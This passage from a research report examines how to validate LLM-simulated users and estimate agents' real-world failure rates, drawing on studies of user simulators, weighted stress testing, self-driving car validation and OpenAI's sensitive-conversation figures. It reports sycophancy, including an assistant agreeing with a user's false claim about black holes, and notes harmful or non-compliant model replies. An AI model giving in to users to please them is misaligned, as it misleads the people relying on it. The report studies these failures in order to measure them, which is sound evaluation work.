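| Challenged the user, correctly | 19.3% | 21.1% |
| Challenged the user, incorrectly | 23.8% | 48.8% |
| Endorsed a correct position | 7.2% | 16.2% |
| Endorsed an incorrect position | 12.2% | 58.1% |

In one conversation, a user argued that, seen from outside, nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the assistant agreed. The real user then repeated the argument, while Luna, playing the same user, objected that it was wrong.

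After endorsements, Luna differs from real users by 9 percentage points when the assistant is right and by 46 when it is wrong. Switching to a more accurate assistant would make Luna look more realistic without any change to Luna. The exact figures are uncertain because the model that judged correctness belongs to the same family as Luna, but a judge from another company produced a similar pattern for challenges.

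Zhou and colleagues saw a related effect on τ-bench when they replaced the agent, GPT-5.2, with Gemini 3.1 Pro for five of their simulators. They still compared the simulators with people who had talked to GPT-5.2. One simulator's score for communication style rose from 51.6 to 71.6, but the overall ranking of the five barely changed. A change of agent may therefore affect simulators' rankings less than their scores. The researchers didn't test the new agent with people, so they don't know how it would have changed human behaviour.

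A shop faces this problem whenever it replaces its agent. If the new agent asks for an order number in its first reply, real customers will probably give the number earlier than they used to. A simulated customer who also gives it earlier will look unrealistic compared with transcripts from the old agent.

### Two records with opposite verdicts

The simulator humanlm-opinion is among the closest to real users by one standard and the furthest from them by another. In *HumanLM*, Wu, Choi and colleagues (2026) trained models to work out what a person believes, feels and wants before writing that person's reply. The opinion version uses about 46,000 comments from 4,600 Reddit users on personal issues such as family conflicts.

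On WildChat coding conversations, it had a Jensen–Shannon divergence of .247, almost the same as the best of 24 simulators. On τ-bench, it came last of 31 on the User-Sim Index, with 46.9 out of 100. Seven simulators appear in both studies:

| Simulator | Divergence on WildChat coding (lower is closer) | τ-bench index (higher is closer) | τ-bench calibration error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | .246 | 61.7 | 10.1 |
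| humanlm-opinion | .247 | 46.9 | 19.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | .334 | 62.4 | 12.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | .343 | 67.8 | 15.5 |
| UserLM-8b | .349 | 62.0 | 14.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | .427 | 63.2 | 10.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | .469 | 64.6 | 13.1 |

The two measures of similarity rank these simulators in roughly opposite order, with a rank correlation of −0.68. This could be chance, since there are only seven simulators and six of them are within about six points of each other on the index. But there is no sign that a simulator that does well on one record will do well on the other. Ranking the simulators by calibration error, which measures how far off a simulator's estimate of the agent's success rate is, gives a third order.

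The different tasks probably explain most of humanlm-opinion's poor result on τ-bench. On WildChat, it received a short goal and could pursue it in any way a person might. On τ-bench, it had to play a named customer with order numbers, conditions and fallback options. Its training on Reddit comments about family conflicts gave it little practice at giving an agent details such as a postcode. Its lowest score on τ-bench was 19.5, for how much information it gave and how early. A simulator would get that score if all the rates compared were about nine times too high or too low.

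The tasks don't easily explain the whole table. Gemini 3.1 Pro is much newer and stronger than Llama 3.3 70B and should find the τ-bench instructions easier to follow, yet it scores lower on the index. The index is based mostly on counts of words and phrases, whereas Mehri and colleagues compare descriptions of behaviour. The real users also differ, since WildChat users had their own goals and the τ-bench participants were paid to play a role. Applying the description method to the 495 human conversations from τ-bench would show how much of the disagreement comes from the measures.

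Measures of a simulator's quality can still disagree when the tasks and the real users are the same. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues tested six simulators on 351 real work sessions. MIMESIS-9B, a model trained to simulate users, tied for second place in similarity to the population of real users. But it came last in a test of whether simulated users rank nine agents in the same order as real users do. The simulator that did best in that test came fourth in similarity.

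The differences a score can detect also depend on what the record contains. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* compares simulated customers' decisions with verified purchases and finds that the distortion is concentrated among customers who eventually didn't buy. Comparing chat messages alone would not reveal this.

The τ-bench result is more relevant than the WildChat one to a shop that tests a customer service agent, and gives the shop a good reason to avoid humanlm-opinion. A developer of coding assistants could reasonably decide the opposite. Both have to choose which record is relevant before they calculate a score.

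### What a reference standard would contain

A reference standard is an agreed basis for deciding which departures from real users are wanted in a test. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) includes a written specification that could form part of one. The specification requires a simulated user to express everything the original user wanted and nothing more, keep to the persona, and write understandable messages that don't reveal its instructions. Repeated runs with an unchanged agent should also give stable results. A conversation that sounds natural is still invalid if the simulated user leaves out a request or adds information that the original user never gave.

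These rules suit a simulator that imitates a recorded conversation. A stress test often has no original conversation to imitate, so its standard has to settle other matters. For the shop's test of threats, it might look like this:

| Entry | Question it answers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What conclusion should the test support? | Whether threats make the agent pay refunds that the policy forbids |
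| Plausible range | What could some real user do? | Anything a customer can type or upload within 30 messages, without access to the agent's instructions |
| Severity | How bad is each failure, and for whom? | A forbidden refund of £40 costs the shop £40, but revealing a customer's address could put that person in danger |
| Frequency | How often does the behaviour occur, or what rates does the evidence allow? | Between zero and 600 per million conversations with last year's agent |

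Simulated users have to fall within the plausible range as a group as well as individually. One customer may well make threats in flawless paragraphs, but it isn't plausible that every threatening customer does.

Different entries need people with different knowledge to fill them in. Whoever orders the test can state its purpose. Fraud investigators and complaints staff know what dishonest customers try, and clinicians know how people in crisis write. They may also have evidence of how often these behaviors occur. If they don't, the standard should give a range instead of a single guessed figure.

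Severity is harder to settle because it involves a conflict of interest. An agent that demands proof from every customer with a missing parcel will pay fewer liars, but it will turn away honest customers who have no proof. Paying a liar costs the shop money, while refusing an honest customer costs the customer money, so a shop that alone decides how serious each mistake is has a reason to underrate wrongful refusals. When an assistant can do serious harm, a regulator, an independent auditor or representatives of the users should have a say.

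The designers of a shared benchmark make many of these decisions for everyone who uses it when they describe the simulated users and choose which outcomes to score as correct. Researchers who evaluate simulators usually leave the decisions to others. For instance, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues compare simulated users' ranking of agents with a reference ranking that the tester supplies, and state that constructing the reference ranking is outside their framework.

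### Whether a stated purpose is enough

A tester might reply that all this is unnecessary, because anyone who knows the purpose of a test can tell which differences are wanted. Some of the literature suggests this too. *Sim4IA-Bench* (2025) notes that a simulator's requirements depend on whether it will be used for training or evaluation. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026), a review of AI tutoring, describes validating simulated students for a particular use, because a simulator that is valid for one use may not be valid for another.

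A stated purpose settles the example with the four clusters. If the shop wants to test resistance to threats, it wants simulator B's threats and not simulator A's thanks. But the purpose doesn't determine which threats are fair. Suppose one team writes single angry sentences, while another has a language model argue for 40 messages with invented legal citations. The agent gives in to 2% of the first team's simulated customers and 60% of the second's. Both teams followed the stated purpose, but the shop can't tell whether it has a problem until someone decides what a real customer could plausibly do.

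A simulator can also fail to serve a purpose that everyone agrees on. Some benchmarks use simulated users to test for sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to give in to users to please them. These tests need simulated users who disagree even when the assistant is right. Huang points out that a simulator like GPT-6 Luna applies pressure mainly when the assistant is wrong, so the test measures fact-checking instead. An assistant that changes its answer in response may be accepting a valid correction. Huang found this problem by comparing the simulator's reactions with those of real users in the same situations, and stating the test's purpose more clearly would not have revealed it.

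A team can choose a test's purpose after seeing the results. If its simulated customers never lose patience, the team can say it meant to test the agent with cooperative customers. If they forget what they wanted to return and the agent fails, the team can call it a stress test. Almost any difference can be called wanted this way. To prevent this, the team has to write down the purpose and the range of plausible user behavior before running the test, and count any behavior outside that range as a simulator fault, even when it exposes an interesting failure in the agent.

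## Checking simulated users when the record of real users falls short

Recorded conversations show how people treated one assistant, but the assistant being tested is usually a newer one. Researchers have learned more from a limited record by deliberately changing something, such as the assistant's quality or the simulated user's instructions, and checking whether the simulator's behavior or its fidelity score changes as it should.

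### A deliberately bad assistant

Meshi, Balog and colleagues (2026), in *ConvApparel*, tested whether simulated shoppers react to a worse assistant as people do. They paid 897 people to look for clothes and shoes that suited their own taste, and collected 4,146 conversations. About a fifth of the shopping tasks went to a deliberately bad assistant. The researchers told it to misread a keyword, dwell on the shopper's least important requirement and add fun facts, and its product search worked from incomplete information.

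After each task, participants reviewed the conversation and marked how they had felt at each turn. The rate of reported frustration rose from 0.06 with the good assistant to 0.16 with the bad one, and the rate of satisfaction fell from 0.38 to 0.23. With a realistic simulator, both rates should change in the same direction and by about as much.

Meshi and colleagues call this check counterfactual validation. It has three steps:

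1. Build the simulator only from conversations with the good assistant.
2. Have it talk to the bad assistant.
3. Compare its behaviour with that of the people who talked to the bad assistant.

They tried it on two simulators built on Google's Gemini models. One looked up the three most similar recorded conversations before writing each message, and the other was fine-tuned on the recordings. For comparison, they used a simulator that had only written instructions, including one to end the conversation if it became too annoyed.

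The table shows how much each simulator differed from people when both used the bad assistant. The figures are Kolmogorov–Smirnov distances, which run from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. The last column compares two groups of people who used the good assistant.

| Behaviour | Prompted | Example-based | Fine-tuned | Two groups of people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
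| Number of turns | .872 | .649 | .436 | .033 |
| Words written | .755 | .557 | .154 | .045 |
| Preferences stated | .838 | .500 | .243 | .017 |
| Recommendations accepted | .201 | .102 | .015 | .095 |
| Recommendations rejected | .115 | .028 | .088 | .029 |
| Greetings and thanks | .068 | .147 | .177 | .079 |

The prompted simulator hardly adapted to the bad assistant and "remain[ed] unnaturally polite and patient" (Meshi and Goldman 2026, a shorter account also called *ConvApparel*). The fine-tuned and example-based simulators became more frustrated and accepted fewer recommendations, as people did, although the bad assistant was new to both. In the published table, the fine-tuned simulator is closer to people than the example-based one on 8 of 11 measures, but the accompanying text attributes that result to the example-based one.

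A version of the fine-tuned simulator that was also trained on conversations with the bad assistant matched people's behavior with that assistant less well, at .673 for the number of turns. This is hard to explain, since more relevant training data shouldn't hurt, so chance differences between training runs may account for some of the gaps in the table.

### Measuring the change as well as the match

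The distances in the table show how close a simulator is to people with the bad assistant, but not how much it changed. A simulated shopper who is always irritable could match people well with the bad assistant without reacting to it at all. A tester can check for this by calculating

(S_bad − S_good) − (H_bad − H_good)

where S is the simulator's rate of some behaviour with each assistant and H is the rate for people. If a simulator's frustration is 0.16 with both assistants, it matches people perfectly with the bad one. But its frustration has risen by 0 where people's rose by 0.10, so the formula gives −0.10.

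S and H have to come from the same kind of measurement. Simulated shoppers have no feelings to report, so Meshi and colleagues had a language model judge frustration from the transcripts. Its ratings agreed only weakly with participants' own reports (a rank correlation of 0.17). Human raters who read the transcripts did no better (0.12), but they agreed fairly well with the model (0.49). A tester should therefore compare the model's ratings of simulated shoppers with its ratings of people, not with people's own reports.

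Meshi and colleagues also trained a detector to estimate the probability that a conversation came from a person. Its estimates for simulated conversations, including those from the fine-tuned simulator, averaged 0.004. Simulated users can therefore react to a bad assistant in a fairly human way and still be easy to recognise. Detectors can also mistake simulated conversations for human ones. One trained only on the prompted simulator's conversations gave the fine-tuned simulator's an average of 0.963, because it had learned to recognise the prompted simulator's habits.

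The experiment covers only one kind of bad assistant. A simulator that passed might still react wrongly to a repetitive or long-winded assistant. The participants also knew they were using a prototype that might work badly, which could have made them more forgiving than ordinary customers.

A shop's records may already include a bad period, such as a week when the order lookup was broken, so the shop may not need to build a bad agent. It could build its simulator from the other weeks, recreate the broken lookup, and compare the simulated conversations with the real ones from the week it broke. If frustration rose from 6% to 16% of conversations, the shop would need about 150 conversations from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise.

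### Replaying a recorded session with a different agent

A shop with only one recorded conversation per customer can still ask what each customer would have done if the agent had behaved differently. It can't find out by resending the recorded messages, because a complaint about a mistake makes no sense if the agent didn't make that mistake.

*SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) builds simulated users from 89 recorded sessions in which developers worked with coding agents. Language models turn each recording into a list of the user's requests, with what would satisfy each one and what led the user to make it. After each message from the agent being tested, the simulator checks which requests the agent has met and which new ones now apply, then writes a reply in the user's style.

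In one session, a real user asked for a small change to a command, then for a review of the change. The review suggested adding a hint for people who use the command, and the user asked for that too. In two replays with a new agent, the simulated user asked for the hint only in the one where the agent's review suggested it.

The researchers tested their simulator and three others in three ways:

- **Replication.** The simulator receives the real conversation up to a certain point and writes the user's next message, or the next three. A language model rates how similar the result is to what the user really wrote, in content and style.
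- **Robustness.** The researchers paraphrase the recorded messages, merge some of them and repeat the test. A simulator that relies on the exact wording of the recording should do worse.
- **Adaptation.** The simulator talks to two versions of an agent. One repeats the actions that the real user objected to, such as saving changes without permission, and the other avoids them. The careful agent should do better.

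For the third test, each agent's score is

share of goals met × (n_real + 1) / (n_sim + 1)

where n_real and n_sim are the numbers of messages that the real and simulated users sent after the opening request. Suppose the real user sent five and both agents meet 80% of the goals. If the simulated user sends two messages to the careful agent and seven to the other, their scores are 1.6 and 0.6. The win rate is how often the careful agent scores higher, with ties counting as half, so 50% means that the simulator made no difference between the agents.

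| Simulator | Similarity, original sessions | Similarity, reworded sessions | Careful agent's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has only the user's goals | 25.6 | 25.2 | 55.1% |
| Plays a terse colleague who reveals one requirement at a time | 33.2 | 33.1 | 50.6% |
| Has the recorded messages and rules for when to send them | 45.9 | 44.7 | 55.6% |
| SWE-WhatIf | 49.1 | 45.1 | 66.3% |

Only SWE-WhatIf clearly distinguished the two agents, with the careful agent winning 52 tasks and losing 23. The simulator that had the recorded messages sounded almost as much like the real users but seldom adapted. In 96% of its replays, it let the agent continue at some point where the real user had stepped in, usually because none of the recorded messages fitted the new situation.

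Simulated users often keep objecting when there is nothing to object to, or find something else to ask for. With SWE-WhatIf, the simulated user sent the careful agent fewer messages in only 43% of tasks. In about half of its replays, it asked for work that the real user had never requested, such as another round of checks.

A higher win rate isn't necessarily more realistic, either. A simulated user who objected strongly to every mistake would separate the two agents better than a real user would. Nobody knows what the win rate would be with the original developers, so the test can expose a simulator that reacts too little but not one that reacts too much. A shop could get a clearer answer by counting how often the simulated customer complains about mistakes the agent repeats and how often it complains about mistakes the agent avoids.

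The similarity scores also lack a human benchmark. The same person might word a reply differently on another day, and Kim and colleagues didn't measure how similar the two versions would be.

### What a recording leaves out

The method treats silence as approval, so if the real user disliked something but said nothing, the simulated user accepts it. The simulated user also ignores anything the recorded agent didn't do. For example, if only the new agent fills the code with comments, the simulated user has no basis for objecting. The replays are therefore of little use for detecting mistakes that only the new agent makes, which are often the ones developers most want to find.

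Kim and colleagues also asked 16 people to judge simulated versions of themselves, built from their own sessions. The participants marked 49% of the messages as "Sounds like me", 38% as "Partly" and 13% as "Not like me". Five found their simulated selves too formal or wordy, and three said theirs kept insisting on something they would have let go themselves.

These people knew what they had wanted, which an outside rater can only guess. But they hadn't used the agent for that task, so they had to predict what they would have said to it, and such predictions can be wrong. A shop could ask a few willing customers to do the same with a past complaint.

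### Planting known faults

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues tested the measures that people use to judge simulators, whereas the checks so far test the simulators themselves. They planted ten known faults in conversations and checked whether the scores fell. Each faulty conversation had an intact counterpart based on the same real session, with the same agent and the same model playing the user.

Human raters also saw pairs of conversations, one intact and one faulty. The last column shows how often they picked the faulty one, counting "unsure" as half right, so guessing would give 50%.

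| Fault | How the researchers planted it | Raters correct |
|---|---|---|
| Changed goal | Replaced the goal with a similar one, such as a case analysis instead of a court petition | 57% |
| Forgotten requirements | Deleted the requirements from the user's profile, though the opening message still stated them | 53% |
| Approval of broken work | Told the user to accept whatever the agent delivered | 66% |
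| Stopping early | Limited the user to half as many messages as the real user sent, up to 15 | 51% |
| Telling all at once | Told the user to state every requirement in the first two messages | 50% |
| Different writing style | Made the user terse, formal or bureaucratic, in contrast to the real one | 57% |
| Doing the agent's work | Told the user to diagnose problems and suggest fixes | 51% |
| Switched language | Made English speakers continue in Chinese and everyone else in English | 68% |
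| Persistent criticism | Turned annoyance with the original agent into a permanent trait | 51% |
| Favouring one agent | Told the user to excuse one agent's mistakes | 53% |

A simulated user can easily become persistently critical by accident. If a customer was furious because the old agent lost an order, a profile may describe them as "distrustful and demanding". The simulated customer will then distrust the new agent too, however well it performs.

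The researchers counted a fault as detected if at least one measure in a suite gave the faulty conversations reliably lower scores. The measures adapted from SimulatorArena detected six of the ten faults, as did those from SWE-Together, while those from VISTA detected five and those from the User-Sim Index detected none. None of the four suites detected when the simulated user favoured one agent, a fault that could lead a shop to buy the wrong agent.

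The researchers' own suite detected all ten faults. It measures whether simulated users rank agents as real users do, whether as a group they behave like real users, and whether each one keeps the goals, requirements and manner of the person it represents. This is an improvement, but the same team designed the suite and chose the faults, so it might do less well on a different set.

It is also much easier to detect a fault in the average over many conversations than to find the faulty conversations themselves. For five of the faults that affect individual users, the suite's best measure had to discard 90% of the intact conversations to screen out 95% of the faulty ones. A shop can use such scores to compare two simulators, but they aren't accurate enough for choosing which conversations to throw away.

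### When two errors cancel

Stopping early raised some of the fidelity scores because the intact simulator sent too many messages. One part of the group score compares the average number of messages from real and simulated users by dividing the smaller number by the larger and multiplying by 100. Suppose real users send eight messages and simulated users send 24, which gives a score of 33. If the simulated users have to stop after four messages, the score rises to 50, but they leave before checking the agent's work. In the experiment, the score for the mix of actions, such as reporting a bug or adding a request, rose by 18 points out of 100.

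A similar offset may explain why the group measures failed to pick out simulated users who approved broken work unless every user did so. When only some did, the score for the mix of actions usually rose. The intact simulator probably complained too much, so that a few undemanding users brought the average closer to that of real people. Here is how that could happen if real users approve of the work in 40% of their messages:

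| Share of users who approve everything | Approving messages in the whole group | Distance from real users |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20 points |
| A quarter | 37.5% | 2.5 points |
| Half | 55% | 15 points |
| All | 90% | 50 points |

By this measure, the best simulator is the one in which a quarter of the users accept anything.

Combining several measures doesn't solve the problem. The combined scores from SimulatorArena, VISTA and SWE-Together were always better for the group in which every user approved broken work than for the intact group. SWE-Together's score, for example, improves when users make fewer corrections and show less frustration.

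Checks on individual conversations are more reliable here. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues missed early stopping with their group measures but caught it by checking whether each simulated user had kept the real user's requirements. A shop can also test its fidelity score by introducing the fault into real conversations, for example by cutting them in half. Real conversations aren't too long to begin with, so nothing offsets the cut, and a score that doesn't fall can't detect the fault.

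### Sorting planted faults by purpose

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues treat all ten changes as faults, which is right for a simulator meant to represent a particular person. But someone running a stress test may want several of them, including a changed goal and persistent criticism.

Deciding whether a goal has changed takes judgement, even in a replay. In one session, a beginner wanted to start a YouTube channel and chose alternate history as the topic. The simulated user, working with a different agent, chose internet mysteries. Two existing measures gave the simulated user the highest score for consistency, while the new suite classified the choice as a major departure from the user's goal. But the beginner had picked alternate history from the original agent's suggestions, and might well have picked another topic from a different list.

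One way to handle this would be to sort the planted changes by the purpose of the test. The following is a proposal, which nobody seems to have tried:

| Planted change | In a forecast of the success rate | A stress test that would want it |
|---|---|---|
| Changed goal | Unwanted if more common than among real customers | Whether the agent notices that a customer has switched from an exchange to a refund |
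| Persistent criticism | Unwanted if more common than among real customers | Whether the agent stands by a correct answer |
| Approval of broken work | Unwanted if more common than among real customers | Whether the agent admits a mistake that a trusting customer has missed |
| Forgotten requirements | Unwanted if more common than among real customers | Whether the agent remembers a condition that the customer mentioned only once |
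| Stopping early | Unwanted if more common than among real customers | Whether the agent leaves an order half-changed when the customer disappears |
| Favouring one agent | Unwanted | None, if the aim is to compare agents |

Before running the test, the shop would list the changes that should lower the simulator's score and those that should not, then plant both kinds. If it counted only detected faults, as Zhou, Hsu and colleagues do, a measure that penalises every change would get full marks. In a test of whether the agent stands by correct answers, a good measure would lower the score if the simulated customer forgot which item it had bought, but not if it kept complaining.

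The shop may also have to change how it scores the agent. If a customer switches from an exchange to a refund, the refund becomes the correct outcome, but the customer still has to give the agent all the information needed to issue it. And the shop can't rely on a customer who complains about everything to judge whether the agent did well.

### An order of checks for a small budget

A team without the resources to run all of these checks should start with those that take little effort and could each rule out a simulator.

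1. **Read 60 simulated conversations.** Look for customers who forget their task, leave out something essential or claim to have done something impossible. If none of the 60 has a serious fault, the true rate is probably below 5%. This needs no real customers, and there is little point in measuring the style of a simulator that can't keep to its task.

2. **Ask staff who deal with customers whether the behaviour is plausible.** Show them each message with the conversation that led to it, mix in real messages and ask whether some customer might have written it. Their verdicts on the real messages show how often they raise a false alarm. They should also see 20 conversations from the same simulator together, since excessive politeness is invisible in a single one. This may be the only check available for rare or hostile customers who don't appear in the records. It won't find subtle faults,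 though. In the planted-fault experiment, raters picked the faulty conversation only 56% of the time overall, and they often missed even a change of language, so they may not have read very closely.

3. **Plant two or three faults that would ruin this particular test.** For a comparison of agents, one of them should be favouritism. This costs only computing time, and the shop should do it before it trusts any fidelity score.

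4. **Look for a change in the records.** An outage or a new version of the agent shows how customers react to a different assistant, and the shop can check whether simulated customers change in the same way.

5. **Replay sessions in which customers objected to something.** Use one agent that repeats the mistake and one that avoids it. This takes more work, and a small sample may settle nothing. If Kim and colleagues had used a third as many sessions and the careful agent had won about the same share, chance could have explained the result.

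6. **Spend what is left on people.** Have them attempt a selection of the same tasks with at least two agents. A simulator can pass every other check on this list and still give the wrong success rate or put the agents in the wrong order.

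## Turning stress-test failures into estimates for real use

Even a shop that trusts its simulated customers shouldn't expect the failure rate from a stress test to hold after release, because that rate depends on the mix of customers it chose for the test. Suppose hostile customers, who lie or make threats to get money, are 40% of customers in the test and 0.2% in real use. If the agent wrongly pays a refund to 25% of the hostile customers and 1% of the others, it fails in 10.6% of test conversations. If 80% of the test customers were hostile, the same agent would fail in 20.2%.

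When the shop knows how common each kind of customer really is, it can convert the test result with **importance weighting**. Each test conversation gets a weight, which is the probability of that kind of customer in real use divided by the probability in the test:

estimated failure rate = (1/n) × Σ fᵢ × P(xᵢ) / Q(xᵢ)

Here n is the number of test conversations, and fᵢ is 1 if the agent failed in conversation i and 0 if it didn't. P(xᵢ) is the real probability of that kind of customer, and Q(xᵢ) is the test probability. For 1,000 conversations, the calculation looks like this:

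| Customers | Conversations | Failures | Weight | Weighted failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 400 | 100 | 0.2% / 40% = 0.005 | 0.50 |
| Others | 600 | 6 | 99.8% / 60% = 1.663 | 9.98 |
| Total | 1,000 | 106 | – | 10.48 |

Dividing 10.48 by 1,000 gives an estimate of about 1.05% for real use, a tenth of the rate in the test.

One failure with an ordinary customer now counts as much as 333 failures with hostile ones, so the estimate depends almost entirely on six conversations. Chance alone could have put it anywhere from about 0.4% to 2.2%. A test with 1,000 ordinary customers would have given a slightly more precise overall rate.

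The stress test is much better at estimating failures with hostile customers. Its estimate is 500 per million conversations, give or take about 85 if the 0.2% is right. A test that sampled customers as they occur in real use would need about 270,000 conversations to be that precise. If the agent had resisted all 400 hostile customers, the shop could have been 95% confident that such failures would occur fewer than about 15 times per million conversations.

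### When the real share is uncertain

The shop may have only a rough idea of how many of its customers are hostile, because rare behaviour can't be measured precisely from a limited record. If so, it can repeat the calculation across the plausible range.

| Real share of hostile customers | Overall failure rate | Failures with hostile customers, per million conversations | Cost of those failures at £40 each |
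|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 1.00% | 50 | £2,000 |
| 0.2% | 1.05% | 500 | £20,000 |
| 1% | 1.24% | 2,500 | £100,000 |

The uncertainty hardly affects the overall failure rate, but it changes the estimated losses to hostile customers by a factor of 50. A rough guess is enough for a shop that wants the overall rate, but not for one deciding how much to spend on preventing fraud.

The shop can also work backwards from the number of wrong refunds it could tolerate. If it could tolerate 1,000 to hostile customers per million conversations, the agent is acceptable as long as fewer than 0.4% of customers are hostile. Showing that the share is below 0.4% may be easier than estimating it exactly. The shop should keep checking after release, because attackers adapt to what works.

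### What weighting can't correct

Weighting can correct how often each kind of customer appears in the test, but not how the simulated customers behave. Suppose half of the 400 hostile customers made threats, which worked 45% of the time, and half made false claims about missing parcels, which worked 5% of the time, giving the overall failure rate of 25%. If nine in ten real hostile customers make false claims and the rest make threats, the failure rate with real hostile customers is 9%, and the estimate falls from 500 failures per million conversations to 180. The shop can correct this by weighting the two groups separately. But if the simulated threats are more persuasive than real ones, weighting can't correct the estimate, because the 45% is too high.

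A test that omits some real behaviour is a more serious problem. Suppose 5% of real customers send a photo instead of describing the damage, and the agent fails in a fifth of those cases. If the test includes no photos, the estimate stays at 1.05% although the true rate is about 2%. Weighting can't correct this, because the test contains no failures with photos to weight. The formula gives an unbiased estimate only if every situation in which the agent could fail in real use has some chance of appearing in the test.

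The shop can find some of these gaps by adding up the share of real customers in each group it tested. If the shares come to 95%, the test has left out 5% of customers. This check won't reveal behaviour that is missing from both the test and the records.

Very large weights also make the estimate unreliable. If the shop tested 990 hostile customers and only ten ordinary ones, each ordinary conversation would have a weight of about 100. One failure among those ten would put the estimate at 10%, and no failures would put it at 0.05%. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), which applies importance weighting to tests of language models, describes a standard safeguard called defensive sampling, in which the tester draws part of the test from the real mix of cases. If half the test comes from that mix, no weight can exceed 2.

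### Self-driving cars

Researchers who test self-driving cars have used this method on a large scale because serious accidents are rare in ordinary traffic. In *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021) used recordings of drivers in Michigan to calculate how often people brake, accelerate or change lanes at a given speed and distance from other cars. They then built simulated highway traffic that behaves the same way.

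They then made a few of the manoeuvres adversarial. Every second, the program multiplies the natural probability of each manoeuvre a nearby vehicle could make by the chance that it would lead to a crash with the car under test. This score is zero for harmless manoeuvres and for dangerous ones that drivers never make. The program then chooses a manoeuvre for the vehicle with the highest score, based partly on the natural probabilities and partly on these scores, while all the others drive normally. This changed only about 1.5% to 1.7% of nearby vehicles' manoeuvres.

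Each crash is weighted by how often its manoeuvres happen in real traffic relative to the test. If real drivers cut in at such a moment once in 10,000 times, and the program makes simulated drivers do so half the time, a resulting crash counts as 1/5,000 of a crash. If the crash took two such manoeuvres, their weights multiply to 1/25,000,000.

In the adversarial test, one of the two simulated cars crashed in about 1 in 22 drives of 400 metres. In natural traffic, it crashed in about 1 in six million. After weighting, the rates for all five accident types matched those in natural traffic within the experiment's precision. Reaching a set level of precision took about 23,000 drives in the adversarial test, compared with 141 million in natural traffic.

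In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network to decide when a vehicle should make an adversarial manoeuvre. The unweighted crash rate was about 20,000 times the natural one, but the weighted rates again matched. They also compared the speed difference at impact, so they could estimate how severe the crashes would be as well as how many to expect. They then tested a real car on two tracks with virtual traffic around it, and needed 156 drives on one and 117 on the other, instead of more than 20 million on each.

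One version of the training produced more and more crashes as it continued, but the resulting test underestimated the crash rate. A test can therefore find many failures and still give too low an estimate, probably because it keeps producing some kinds of failure and misses others.

Both studies compare the weighted results with simulated natural traffic, not with accidents on public roads. They are strong evidence that the weighting works when the frequencies it uses match real traffic. They don't show that the frequencies did match, and the 2021 recordings covered only dry highways in daylight.

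A shop has no comparable table of what customers do next, because a customer can write anything. But it can still copy the idea of changing very little. The simulator could play an ordinary customer until the agent refuses a refund, and then make a threat half the time. If 1 in 500 real customers makes a threat at that point, a conversation with a threat gets a weight of 0.004 and one without gets 1.996. If the simulator is otherwise realistic, the shop only needs to know how often real customers make a threat at that point.

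### Rare replies from language models

Researchers have applied similar weighting to language models' replies, where they can calculate the weights exactly from the models' own probabilities. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), 1,000 weighted samples gave about the same estimate as 10,000 ordinary ones for most of the harmful requests tested.

*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) draws replies from an altered model that fails more often than the model of interest. As in the shop's test, the estimate is unstable when a few failures carry most of the weight, and it misses failures that the altered model rarely writes. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) avoids using a second model by shifting sampling towards partial replies that seem likely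 to end in a failure.

As with Transluce's propensity bound, predicting failures in real use also requires knowing how often people send the messages that trigger them.

Jones and colleagues, who warned that small trials can miss failures that appear only at scale, developed a way to forecast such failures:

1. For each test query, estimate the probability p that a reply shows the harmful behaviour. A query that has produced only safe replies can still have a small p.
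2. Convert each probability into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line to the relationship ln(share of queries with a higher score) = a × score + b.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n, which gives the probability to expect from the most dangerous of n queries.

The method works because the highest scores tend to rise in a regular way as the number of queries grows. When the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten. That is accurate enough to distinguish a risk of one in a thousand from one in a million, but not for a shop to decide how much money to set aside. Across all the sizes they tried, 34% of the forecasts of the worst query were too low.

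Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution and that attackers don't adapt. They also tested their forecasts only against other queries written by a language model, so the results don't show how well the method predicts what real people will elicit.

The method complements weighting. If a shop has a million conversations a year and 0.2% are with hostile customers, it should expect 2,000 hostile conversations. Suppose it simulates 400 of these and the agent never reveals another customer's address. The shop could estimate how close each conversation came to causing that failure, then extrapolate the trend from 400 conversations to 2,000. This requires running each simulated conversation many times, and the shop still needs to know what share of its real conversations are hostile.

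### Two sets of figures from OpenAI

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports results on difficult cases separately from estimates for real traffic. The difficult cases are conversations that OpenAI selected because they were likely to produce bad replies, meaning replies that don't fully comply with its guidelines. The table compares an October 2025 update of GPT-5 with the August version.

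| Topic | Share of real messages | Bad replies on difficult cases | Reduction on difficult cases | Estimated reduction in real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis and mania | 0.01% | 73% → 8% | 89% | 65% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 0.05% | 23% → 9% | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 0.03% | 50% → 3% | 94% | 80% |

For two of the topics, the improvement looks considerably larger on the difficult cases, probably in part because of how OpenAI chose them. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company built its new tests for mental health and emotional reliance around cases its existing models handled badly. The August version was therefore bound to score poorly on them, which left the update more room to improve.

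Multiplying the columns doesn't give the rate of bad replies in real use. For example, multiplying the 0.05% of messages that suggest suicidal thoughts by the model's 9% rate of bad replies would give 45 bad replies per million messages. But the 9% applies to unusually difficult conversations, not to typical messages from people with suicidal thoughts, and OpenAI states that these error rates don't represent average traffic. OpenAI gives the reduction in bad replies in real traffic but not the rate itself, so readers can't work out how many bad replies remain.

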